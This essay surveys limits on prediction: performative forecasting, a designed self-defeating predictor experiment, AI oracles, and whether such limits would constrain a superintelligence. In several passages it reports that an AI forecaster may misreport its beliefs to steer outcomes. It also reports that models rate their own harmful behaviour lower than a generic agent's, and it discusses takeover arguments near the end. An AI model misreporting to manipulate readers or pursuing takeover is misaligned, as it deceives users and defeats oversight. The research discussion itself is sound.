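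Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to find the stable forecast. The pollster's forecast fell 12.4 points, from 62% to 49.6%, then rose 2.48 points to 52.08%. The ratio of these changes gives β = −0.2, which can be used to calculate s = 0.62 and the stable forecast. This partly answers Palacio-Vera's objection that forecasters don't know R. However, the method works only if the response has this simple form and stays the same from round to round, which can't be relied on in real elections.

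On a video platform, β can be large and positive. Suppose a video's quality accounts for three minutes of viewing (s = 3) and each predicted minute adds another minute and a half (β = 1.5). If the first prediction is zero, retraining raises it to 3, 7.5 and then 14.25 minutes, and it keeps growing. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can stop this growth. With a penalty of strength δ, each new prediction is (s + β × the old one)/(1 + δ). If δ = 3, the prediction settles at 1.2 minutes, but people then watch for 4.8 minutes, four times the prediction, so the forecast doesn't come true. If β is the same for all videos, the predictions still rank them correctly, because a video that is twice as good gets twice the prediction.

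For models with many parameters, the basic theorem comes from Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt in 2020. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account, it uses a number

ρ = εb/γ

where ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, b is how strongly a shift in the data affects the slope of the error that training tries to reduce, and γ is how sharply that error curves around its minimum. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by ρ or less. In the election example, ρ is 0.2.

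The theorem requires the data to change smoothly with the model, and often they don't. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, predict which students will graduate, and schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance is below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence that graduation rates there jump at the cutoff. It also describes a case that behaves like the box, where the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above ½ and 1 otherwise. No forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

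Farina and Perdomo's solution is to choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a smaller average error on the data the mixture produced. In the case that behaves like the box, an equal mixture of the forecasts 50% and 51% is nearly stable. Its average squared error is 0.255, and the best single forecast for the same data, 50%, would have had an error of 0.25. Farina and Perdomo prove that nearly stable mixtures always exist when the error measure is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), however abruptly people respond. Common learning methods find such mixtures if one keeps every model they produce and picks among those models at random.

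That can require very many models, and a large social media platform may be able to introduce only a few dozen a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026) later reduced the number to roughly d × log(1/ε) in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the tolerated error. Cutting the tolerated error to a thousandth of its previous value then adds only a fixed number of models. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. Their method is practical for a model with ten parameters but not for one with billions. If ρ is at most 1, the platform can avoid randomizing, because averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model.

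### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A stable forecast is the best one for the data it has produced. A different forecast would have produced different data, and might have predicted that data more accurately than the stable forecast predicts its own. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find randomized forecasts that are calibrated in the blended sense, even if people's responses jump. He also shows that such a stable forecast can be about the worst one available. In his example, an event has a probability of p + 0.01 after a forecast p of up to 50%, and p − 0.01 after a higher one. To be calibrated, the forecaster mixes 50% with a figure very slightly above it. The event is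 then close to a coin toss, and the average squared error is about 0.25. If the forecaster always said 100%, the event would happen 99% of the time, and the error would be 0.01.

A forecaster can therefore reduce errors by learning about the world or by changing it to fit the forecast, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Steering can also reward dishonesty. Suppose announcing a probability p that a concert will sell out makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The honest announcement is 50%, with an average squared error of 0.25. Announcing 100% makes the true probability 80% and cuts the error to 0.20, so a forecaster who cares only about this score will say 100% while believing 80%. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post on an online forum, describes this problem for an AI system built to answer questions. Such a system may misreport its beliefs even when a self-consistent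 forecast exists, and even under a scoring rule that would reward honesty if forecasts had no influence.

Retraining avoids this incentive because each round treats the latest data as given and doesn't reward the model for influencing them. It can still settle on a harmful forecast. For example, a hospital might operate only on patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 50%. Patients with a certain condition survive 60% of the time with the operation and 10% of the time without it. A prediction of 60% comes true because surgeons operate, but a prediction of 10% also comes true because they don't.

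Both forecasts are self-consistent and perfectly calibrated. A hospital that starts with the 10% forecast will never see it fail, since its new records will contain no patients with this condition who had the operation. Choosing the more accurate forecast would not help the patients either, because that is the 10% forecast. Its average squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the 60% forecast, since outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone dies.

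## Could the limit be demonstrated in a real machine, and how would one avoid it?

A hospital's forecast changes what happens because surgeons read it. In a machine, a wire can feed the forecast back into the process being predicted. In August 2026, Wani and colleagues published a design for a laboratory experiment that runs a program to predict its own result and then produces the opposite. They provide proofs and estimates of cost and error, but have not carried out the experiment.

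### An experiment that contains its own predictor

The design starts with a predictor, A, which can be any program that reads the full description of an experiment and forecasts its result. A must always finish within a known number of steps. The description is a finite text that lists the circuit, the settings, the timing and the rule for reading the result. For every such A, there is an experiment, C, that defeats it:

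1. C contains its own complete description, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible, and gives it to A.
2. A runs and produces a forecast b, which is 0 or 1.
3. A controller sets the recorded bit, X, to 1 − b.
4. C runs its internal calculation backward, which clears everything from its memory except X. A detector then reads X.

If preparing the description takes at most 2,000 steps and A takes at most 10,000, C can set X at step 12,001, when A is sure to have finished.

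C resembles Scriven's avoider, but A's time limit removes Lewis and Richardson's objection that the predictor and the avoider might wait forever for each other. Like the avoider, C does not defeat every predictor. Another program, B, which has slightly more time than A, can predict C correctly by running A on C's description and reversing A's forecast, though the same construction then gives a different experiment that defeats B.

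### One photon and two detectors

In the optical version, an ordinary computer runs A and reverses its forecast. The computer then controls a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, a device that splits light between two paths and recombines it. A single photon meets a half-silvered mirror and enters a superposition of both paths. One path contains a phase shifter, which can delay the light wave by part of a wavelength. A second half-silvered mirror recombines the paths, and there is a detector at each of the two exits, D₀ and D₁. If the phase shift is φ, then

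chance of a click at D₀ = cos²(φ/2)

chance of a click at D₁ = sin²(φ/2)

With a phase of 0, the waves cancel at D₁ and the photon always reaches D₀. With a phase of π, or half a wavelength, they cancel at D₀ and the photon always reaches D₁. So the controller sets the phase to π if A forecasts D₀ and to 0 if A forecasts D₁.

The phase must be set correctly before the photon reaches the shifter. In the design, the photon is already traveling while the computer works, so it needs a long path. Light travels about 200 meters through optical fiber in a microsecond, so a predictor that takes a millisecond would need 200 kilometers of fiber. The proof does not require the photon to be traveling during the computation, so a laboratory could set the phase first and then release the photon.

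Physicists have built the optical parts. Jacques, Wu and colleagues used a 48-meter interferometer whose setting they could switch within 40 nanoseconds, while a photon was in flight (*Experimental realization of Wheeler's delayed-choice GedankenExperiment*). Švarc, Hloušek and colleagues used a click at one detector to change an interferometer's phase in real time (*Feedforward-enhanced Fock state conversion with linear optics*, 2020). Neither experiment used a forecast to control the setting.

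Real equipment sometimes sends the photon to the wrong detector. Wani and colleagues count only the runs in which exactly one detector clicks, and show that among these

chance of an error ≤ (1 − V)/2 + sin²(δ/2) + d(1 − η)/η

Here V is the visibility, which measures how completely the waves cancel and equals 1 when they cancel perfectly. The typical phase error is δ, the chance of detecting a photon that enters is η, and the chance of a false click at a detector is d.

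The interferometer that Švarc and colleagues built had a visibility of 99.55% and let through about 20% of the light, and their detectors caught about 65% of what arrived. That makes η about 0.13, so most runs would give no result. If the phase were off by one degree and the chance of a false click were one in a million, the limit on the error would be about 0.23%, nearly all of it from imperfect cancellation. The 94% visibility that Jacques and colleagues measured would raise the limit to about 3%.

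An error here means the photon goes where A forecast. Noise would therefore make A's forecast right by accident in at most about one run in 430. If the visibility fell to zero, A would be right half the time.

### Why the failure is not quantum

A's forecast is wrong because the phase depends on it, not because of quantum chance. Photons are a standard example of quantum chance, and with a phase of π/2 each detector would have a 50% chance of clicking. But the design uses only the phases 0 and π, for which anyone who knows the phase can predict with certainty which detector will click.

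Wani and colleagues agree that the obstruction is computational and that classical hardware would in principle be enough to demonstrate it. A laptop could run A on the text of the laptop's own program and then switch on whichever of two lamps A did not predict.

They give several reasons for using quantum hardware anyway. Quantum circuits are already reversible, as step 4 requires, and engineers know how to protect them from errors. The systems that control them also increasingly combine analysis with fast feedback, so a forecast could influence the experiment it describes. Only the last reason is strong. The calculation has to be reversible only if it runs on a quantum circuit, so reversibility is not a reason to choose one over a laptop.

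Running the whole design on a quantum computer would also take a lot of resources. The requirements grow only polynomially with the predictor's length and running time, but they start high. Such a computer protects each unit of quantum information, or qubit, by spreading it over many physical qubits. The number of physical qubits grows as the square of the code distance, which measures the amount of protection. For a predictor k bits long, Wani and colleagues give 3k + 1 as an example distance. A predictor of 1,000 bits, the length of a sentence or two, would then need on the order of nine million physical qubits for each protected qubit. A demonstration could use much less protection, but the optical version with an ordinary computer would show the same thing.

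### What the design adds to the theorem

In Wolpert's first theorem, the question a device cannot answer correctly is about the device's own answer. In the laboratory design, the question is which of two detectors will click, and any bystander can check that. The design also specifies a schedule and a limit on the hardware it needs. But its result is narrower, since it applies only to programs with a deadline whose forecasts can affect the experiment.

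Most of these ideas predate 2026. Landsberg and Evans's contrary computer dates from 1970. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applied Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem about computational shortcuts to decisions with a deadline. He concluded that any general method of predicting such decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders do, and stressed that quantum chance is not the cause. The main additions in 2026 are a procedure for turning any given predictor into a particular experiment and the resulting rule for designing machines.

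A successful run of the experiment would show that the equipment worked, but it would not really test the theorem. If the photon kept going to the detector that A had forecast, physicists would look for a faulty phase shifter or a programming error, because the opposite result follows from the wiring.

### The path from forecast to result

The proof needs a particular chain of causes within a single run:

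description of the experiment → forecast → control setting → result

The proof applies only if the predictor can read the description of the current experiment and its forecast can reach something that changes the result. Wani and colleagues call this chain the forbidden causal path. If the forecast goes into a log file that nothing reads until the run is over, the proof does not apply and the forecast may be right.

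Older controllers for quantum experiments only played back a prepared sequence of pulses, so they could not form this path. Newer ones can store descriptions, analyze them and react quickly, but an engineer would still have to connect these functions in the right way.

Wani and colleagues call a controller "Gödel-safe" if it blocks the path. It may still use measurements to steer the experiment as it runs. It may also analyze its own program if the analysis affects only records or later runs. To enforce the rule, they suggest keeping programs and data in separate memories, or using hardware that stops the predictor's output from reaching the controls. A compiler could also reject programs that refer to themselves.

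They give two forms of their definition and wrongly treat them as equivalent. The first forbids any causal path from the description to the controls, which would stop a machine from following its own instructions. The second, which is evidently the one they intend, is much weaker and forbids only paths that pass through the predictor.

Separate memories may not be enough either. By Kleene's theorem, a program can reconstruct its own text without reading the memory that holds its instructions, and it can carry its own copy of A. A controller that runs arbitrary programs could therefore complete the path even if the official predictor had no connection to the controls. Wani and colleagues recognize that a safeguard has to stop every such program. The surest safeguards seem to be restricting the controller to a fixed set of routines or giving it too little time or memory to run A.

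### Quantum error correction

Wani and colleagues' main application is the error correction that quantum computers need. The computer repeatedly checks groups of qubits for signs of error. A program called a decoder uses the results to infer what has probably gone wrong and triggers corrections while the computation continues. The decoder has to be fast, and one system they cite completes the loop in 446 nanoseconds.

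The decoders in the demonstrations that Wani and colleagues discuss are already Gödel-safe, because they apply a fixed routine to the check results and never see their own instructions. Wani and colleagues worry about future decoders that might inspect their own pending instructions to save time. Such a decoder could come close to completing the forbidden path, and some program would then make its predictions fail.

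Blocking the path means giving up some useful abilities. A decoder could not adjust its model in response to its own workload, or check its queue and reschedule tasks when it was busy. Engineers would have to allow time for the longest possible calculation every time, even if most finished much sooner. Wani and colleagues compare this to programming languages whose compilers reject some harmless programs to guarantee a property of the rest.

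The tradeoff is worthwhile if someone needs a guarantee that covers every program the machine could run, and error correction depends on worst-case guarantees. The danger looks smaller in everyday operation. A decoder that works differently when its queue is long is reacting to its own state, but it isn't reversing a forecast, and many such reactions still allow a correct forecast. The theorem shows that a harmful program exists, but gives no reason to expect one to arise by accident.

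Wani and colleagues also suggest using their construction to test digital twins, the simulators that some companies and laboratories use to model particular quantum processors. If someone claimed that a digital twin could predict every individual result, even when its output controlled the run, the construction would produce an experiment on which the twin failed. Most digital twins predict only statistics or later runs, so the test does not apply to them.

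### When people read the forecast

AI researchers have proposed similar barriers for systems that answer people's questions, mainly because they worry that such a system might choose its answers to manipulate the people who read them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a "counterfactual oracle" that is rewarded only when nobody sees its answer. On a few randomly chosen occasions, the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. People read the answer the rest of the time. The oracle's best strategy is therefore always to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

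However, the forecast is less accurate when people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the correct hidden forecast was 6, but publishing it raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the training did not reward finding it.

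*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants predictions that keep themselves from coming true. A warning that a bridge will collapse unless someone repairs it is most useful if it leads to the repair. A Gödel-safe controller lacks this benefit within a run. If it predicted from its own program that the current run would damage the equipment, the rule would not let it use that forecast to change the run.

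*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting forecasts affect outcomes but preventing those outcomes from affecting the predictor's training, so that the predictor is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system released a given answer, and a separate program decides which answer to release. If several answers would come true, the program chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect. If none would, it can release the one that comes closest.

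## Would these limits hold back a superintelligence?

Many forecasts never reach the thing they describe, and an engineer can keep a forecast about a machine away from that machine's controls. Whether a theorem limits a superintelligence therefore depends on what the superintelligence is trying to predict. The table gives six examples.

| Task | Does an impossibility proof apply? | What else limits the forecast |
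|---|---|---|
| A secret weather forecast | No | Measurement errors, which chaos magnifies |
| A published election forecast | Only if voters' reactions jump | Knowing how voters will react |
| A sealed prediction of a person's choice | Not if the person is too slow to work it out | Knowledge of the person, and chance |
| Bidding against an equally capable rival | Yes, if each gains by outguessing the other | The rival's secrecy and use of chance |
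| Forecasting a world shaped by its own actions | Only to a complete simulation that includes itself | Other people's reactions |
| Foretelling its own next decision | Yes, to any method meant to work for every decision | What it knows about itself |

### Forecasts that stay secret

If a superintelligence forecasts the weather and tells nobody, no diagonal argument applies, because the weather doesn't respond to the forecast by doing the opposite. Heat from the computer may eventually affect a chaotic atmosphere, but the obstacle to prediction is that small errors grow. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, report that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the place's past climate.

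A pollster can adjust an election forecast for the effect of publishing it, at least approximately, unless a small change in the published figure could shift a large number of votes. A superintelligence would probably be better at finding the right figure, but it would still have to learn how much voters trust it.

A sealed prediction of one person's choice is harder to classify, because the person may know that it exists. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A man can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. Beforehand, a predictor studies him and forecasts his choice. It puts $1 million in the opaque box if it expects him to take only that box, and nothing if it expects him to take both. He then has plenty of time to choose. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about what he should do,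 but whether such a predictor could exist is a separate question.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that ordinary statistics would be enough. The puzzle arises when someone who treats his own choice as evidence about the prediction expects more money from taking one box. If the predictor is right with probability R about either choice, this requires

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

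so R only has to exceed 0.5005. A predictor could probably do that well with facts such as a person's age, birthplace and grades. Near-perfect accuracy is another matter. People can reconsider after the predictor has filled the boxes, and Neal argues that it would have to simulate their thoughts, which may be beyond any possible technology.

If a superintelligence could run such a simulation, none of the theorems would stop it from predicting the man, because he never sees the prediction and can't work it out himself unless he can outpace the machine. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) also says that the theorem that every predictor fails somewhere does not resolve the paradox.

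Their analysis does show that random choice limits the predictor. If the man takes both boxes with probability ¾ regardless of the prediction, the predictor can be right at most 75% of the time. It also can't be right more than half the time for each kind of choice. If it predicts "both" in 90% of cases, it is right 90% of the time when he takes both boxes but only 10% of the time when he takes one.

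Knowing that a prediction exists might affect people even when they don't know what it is. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a version of Newcomb's problem with real money, in which a box contains $3 if an AI system has predicted that the participant will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The first study, with 200 participants, tested whether people take only that box more often when an AI makes the prediction than in a random control condition. A superintelligence could easily allow for any such effect, because the effect does not depend on which choice the machine has predicted.

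### What a weaker opponent can do

A person facing a superintelligence is like Scriven's avoider with far too little time to calculate. Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, studied a version of this race with many rounds. In each round, an evader picks 0 or 1 and a predictor tries to name the same digit. Both know what happened in earlier rounds, but neither sees the other's current choice. Hibbard proved that for any limit on computing time, there is a predictor that eventually stops making mistakes against any evader program that keeps within the limit. It works by elimination:

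1. In round n, the predictor runs every evader program up to n symbols long on the record of past predictions, for as long as the limit allows.
2. It discards the programs whose output doesn't match what the evader has done so far.
3. It predicts whatever the first remaining program does next.

Only finitely many programs come before the evader's own in the list, and each can cause only finitely many wrong predictions before the record rules it out. Reversing the predictor's output gives an evader that eventually escapes every predictor within the limit. So the side with enough computing power to simulate the other has the advantage.

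The method takes far too much computation to use, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. Hibbard therefore also tested simple programs that look up past patterns in tables. The winner of each round gained table space and the loser lost some. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the space and kept it.

The weaker side can avoid being predicted by choosing at random, as Scriven's avoider could by flipping a coin, but the choices must be truly random. A program that only imitates randomness eventually loses to an opponent with sufficiently more computing power.

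A system can also escape prediction by learning the forecast before it acts. The box with two lights has almost no computing power, yet it defeats any demon that tells it a prediction. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) bases an impossibility proof on a similar advantage. In its example, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and the total prize grows each time someone continues. Reasoning backward from the last turn, each player should stop at once, but experiments show that people usually continue and earn more. An AI that stopped at once would do worse than ordinary people. If the AI is fairly likely to continue, a human who knows its strategy can choose the best moment to stop and come out ahead. Ismail concludes that if humans can read an AI's strategy, respond rationally and keep their own minds private, no AI could be superhuman in the sense that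 no human ever outperforms it at any game.

The proof assumes that the human has better information than the AI, and Ismail accepts that it fails without that information. Reading the AI's code might not be enough in practice either, because the weaker side needs the forecast or the strategy in a form it can use. Often the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it, and a person with a slower computer may not finish in time.

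Choosing at random takes only a source of chance and the discipline to follow it, but many people lack that discipline. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random a third of the time can't be exploited, yet people fall into patterns. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, do too, although they are good at finding patterns in others. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round games against 15 bots with exploitable habits. The most capable models won more often than people who had played the same bots in an earlier experiment.

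Joshua Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six newer models on matching pennies with unequal prizes. A player should pick each option 50% of the time, even when his prize for one of them is raised, because his opponent could exploit any preference. But when the prize was at its highest, the models chose that option 95 to 99.7% of the time.

Offering the models a random number generator helped, but several of them often did not use it. An opponent who had studied their earlier choices could still earn about 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six. Against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Foster told the models which probabilities to use and offered them the generator, all six came within about three percentage points of those probabilities on average. Fairly ordinary systems can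 therefore defend themselves this way, provided they use the generator.

Randomizing protects only someone who has several acceptable options. A general can toss a coin to choose between two roads, but this doesn't help if only one road is open or the enemy can guard both.

### Bidding against an equal

Equally capable rivals can predict each other's bids in some auctions but not in others. Suppose a contract is worth $100 million to each of two AI systems, and the highest sealed bid wins. Each would gain by slightly outbidding any lower bid from the other, so both bid close to $100 million, and each can correctly forecast the other's bid.

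Now suppose both systems must pay their bids even if they lose, like two companies that spend money developing the same drug. Any predictable bid is then a mistake. If one system's rival foresees a bid of $60 million, the rival will bid slightly more and win. If the rival foresees $100 million, it will bid nothing, and the first system could have won with a far smaller bid. In equilibrium, each system picks its bid at random, with every amount from zero to $100 million equally likely.

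Wolpert's second theorem applies to rivals like these if they can prepare independently. In any group of distinguishable machines, at most one can be guaranteed to predict all the others, so among ten such systems, at least nine lack this guarantee. Allowing errors may not help much, since two rivals whose questions clash half the time can't both be more than 75% accurate.

This gives little comfort to anyone else. Two systems that can't outguess each other may still be able to predict everyone weaker than themselves.

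### The case that ordinary limits come first

On one view, the theorems describe contrived cases that a superintelligence would seldom meet. The only quantity that some of Wolpert's devices fail to infer is their own answer, and the box with two lights poses no problem if nobody presses its buttons. By contrast, missing data, chaos and limited computing power affect almost every forecast.

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos would limit even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power, if it still had to obey the laws of physics. On some tasks, such as pinball, they argue that it could not do much better than people. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a forum post that disputes such arguments, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold with every collision. At that rate, an error the size of an atom grows to more than two centimeters after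 twelve collisions.

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how far this affects the brain as a whole. Even if the whole brain is chaotic, the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and someone who wants to influence a million people may need only the statistics. AI Impacts, which published their essay, says that a superintelligence would have little advantage if humans are already close to the best possible performance on many skills, but a serious one if humans are far from it on important skills. Strict limits on long-range weather forecasting don't show how much room there is for improvement in persuasion or engineering.

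In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, Neil Lawrence (2026) asks whether practical limits like these could be proved as a theorem. He divides what the demon needs into laws, data and computation, and asks whether proving any of them irreducible would rule out demon-like intelligences. He answers "I don't know". Part of the answer is known for computation, where no shortcut can work for every program. But a machine could be far more capable than people without such a shortcut.

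Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, goes further and claims to prove that an intelligent agent can't in general work out how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. The argument starts from a standard fact about chaos. If an initial error ε grows at least as fast as Cεe^(λt), where C is a constant and λ is the rate of growth, then it reaches any tolerance δ by the time

T = (1/λ) × log(δ/Cε)

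Ganguly then says that finding the exact horizon runs into the halting problem. Proving this would require showing how to turn any halting question into a question about a prediction horizon, but the paper offers only a sketch and doesn't show this. Its own formula suggests that the horizon can be computed. The halting problem is undecidable because a program may run forever, but here the error is certain to reach δ by time T. An agent that knows the system's exact law can compare its forecasts with more precise simulations one step at a time, over a fine grid of starting states, and the search will end. An agent that doesn't know the law can't do this, but the obstacle is missing information rather than undecidability.

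The paper also appeals to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system of the relevant kind cannot prove its own consistency. Ganguly does not show that a bound on forecasting errors is a consistency statement of this kind. Gödel's theorem and the limits from chaos are both valid, but the paper doesn't establish the new result that is supposed to follow from combining them.

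Unsolved problems are also easy to mistake for impossible ones. For decades, no one knew whether smooth Navier–Stokes flows could break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that they can if an outside force drives the fluid. This was a single question with a definite answer, which a long enough search through possible proofs would have found. By contrast, no AI will find an algorithm that can tell, for every starting point, whether a speck in one of the fluids that compute will reach a given region. A superintelligence might still answer this for a great many individual starting points.

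### The case that self-reference becomes common

The opposing view is that these cases look contrived only because today's forecasters have little influence. An astronomer can ignore her forecast's effect on Jupiter, but a system that set prices, directed traffic and advised governments could not ignore its own effects, because much of what it forecast would depend on what it did next. Hibbard says that financial markets, economic competition, warfare and politics include versions of his prediction game. If several superintelligences compete in these areas, each one's most important forecasts may be about the others.

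This view seems right about rivals but not about influence in general. A forecast that affects its subject fails for certain only if every possible forecast provokes a result that contradicts it. In a note to his 2017 paper, Wolpert rejects an older claim that a prediction can't take account of the predictor's learning it, and cites adaptive control theory and Bellman's equations, which planners use to choose a series of actions. If V(s) is the total value a planner expects from state s, then

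V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × the average of V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. V appears on both sides because the planner's expectations depend on what it will do later, which depends on what it will expect then.

Suppose a machine earns $8 a day if a planner maintains it. Without maintenance it earns $10, but has a 50% chance of breaking down for good. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. A planner who expects to skip maintenance every day values the machine at about $18. But maintaining it today would then be worth 8 + 0.9 × 18, or about $24, so the planner would abandon the plan and the forecast would be wrong. The only consistent forecast is $80. Maintaining the machine is then worth 8 + 0.9 × 80 = $80, while skipping is worth only 10 + 0.45 × 80 = $46, so the planner maintains it,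 which makes the forecast true.

The more of the world a system controls, the more of its forecasts can work like this. Copies of a system that share the same aims also usually benefit from being predictable to each other. Self-reference seriously undermines a forecast when somebody gains by making it false, as competitors and enemies often do.

Wolpert's work on self-simulation adds a limit that applies even without an adversary. A system that is part of the world can't finish a complete simulation of that world before the events happen. A superintelligence would therefore have to plan with a simplified model of its own later decisions, as people do, and some of those decisions would surprise it.

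### How well do language models predict themselves?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own behavior in *Strangers to Themselves*. They used nine sets of tests and nine models, three of which they ran both with and without extended reasoning. For example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many school and university subjects, and then asked the model to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted and actual rates rose and fell exactly in line, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

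| Who predicted, and from what | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself, from its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, asked about AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' average answer about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
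| The other models' average measured behavior | 0.53 |

The models' answers seem to describe AI assistants in general rather than the models themselves. The models also gave rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. The largest models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behavior.

Wolpert's first theorem doesn't explain why outsiders predict a model better than it predicts itself. Blandfort and Pawar measured the behavior separately from the predictions, so nothing reversed a model's forecast. The theorem applies even to a machine with perfect self-knowledge, whereas these models failed on ordinary questions because they lacked self-knowledge, which better training or better records might supply.

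Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. This improved some of the models' predictions about themselves, but it also changed their behavior, so the new predictions partly described the models as they had been before training. The researchers call this a fixed-point problem. Further rounds of training might make the predictions match the behavior, but this isn't guaranteed.

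Other experiments suggest that models do have some information about themselves. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to predict the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in their own answer to a prompt. Without writing out any reasoning first, the models scored between 38 and 60%. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a difference that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behavior help others predict it more than explanations from other models do, even when those models are stronger.

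But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage in self-prediction for two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each trained on data about its own behavior and on data about the other's. Both became much better at prediction, but neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it after training on the same data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar disagreement in earlier work. Some researchers argue that a model is good at predicting anything similar to it, and that it is most similar to itself.

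Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that while a model processes a prompt, it already represents features of the answer it is about to give. But no single calculation represents how often the model would do something across hundreds of situations, so it can't retrieve that frequency directly.

Models also predict their own performance poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models whether they would succeed at various tasks. All were overconfident, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Several became more overconfident during tasks with many steps. The theorems don't imply this overconfidence either, since a model could correctly expect to fail.

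A computer can predict its own decisions more reliably by running a second copy of its program than by introspection. Given the same input and the same random numbers, the copy makes the same decision. A superintelligence could predict itself this way, but it would have to make each decision twice, and the prediction might come no earlier than the decision itself. The prediction could also be wrong if the original sees the copy's answer before deciding, because the original then has an input that the copy lacked. The prediction will still come true if the original tends to go along with such answers. A superintelligence could also know in advance what it will do by deciding early and keeping to its decision.

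### Does a superintelligence need perfect prediction?

A machine that acts on the world can often succeed without knowing everything the demon knows. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the arguments from chaos against superintelligence would also show that humans can't plan. The post adds that control can replace prediction. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can move chaotically, but a rapid vibration can hold it upright. In a discussion of the essay *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one commenter similarly argues that the more someone can control an outcome, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts.

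Pinball shows how much correction helps. Suppose an instrument locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter. If the error grows fivefold with each collision, the forecast is off by about six centimeters after four collisions. To forecast eight collisions with the same error, the player would need an instrument 625 times as accurate. But a player who can measure the ball and nudge it precisely after every collision can keep the error to about half a millimeter throughout the game with the original instrument.

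A planner can also avoid relying on the part of the future it can't predict. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests asking an AI for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. One such plan is to make several attempts. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 99.9%.

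Wolpert's theorems apply to control as well as prediction, so two distinguishable machines can't both be guaranteed to control each other. For example, two thermostats set to different temperatures can't both keep the same room at their set temperatures. A machine also needs enough power to make its corrections, which is feasible for a pinball but not yet for a storm.

Correction also takes time, and it works only if the first mistake isn't final. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* concludes that chaos would not prevent a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity and taking over. Its arguments do show that nobody has proved otherwise. But an attempted takeover might depend on many people's reactions to unprecedented events, and the machine might not get a second try.
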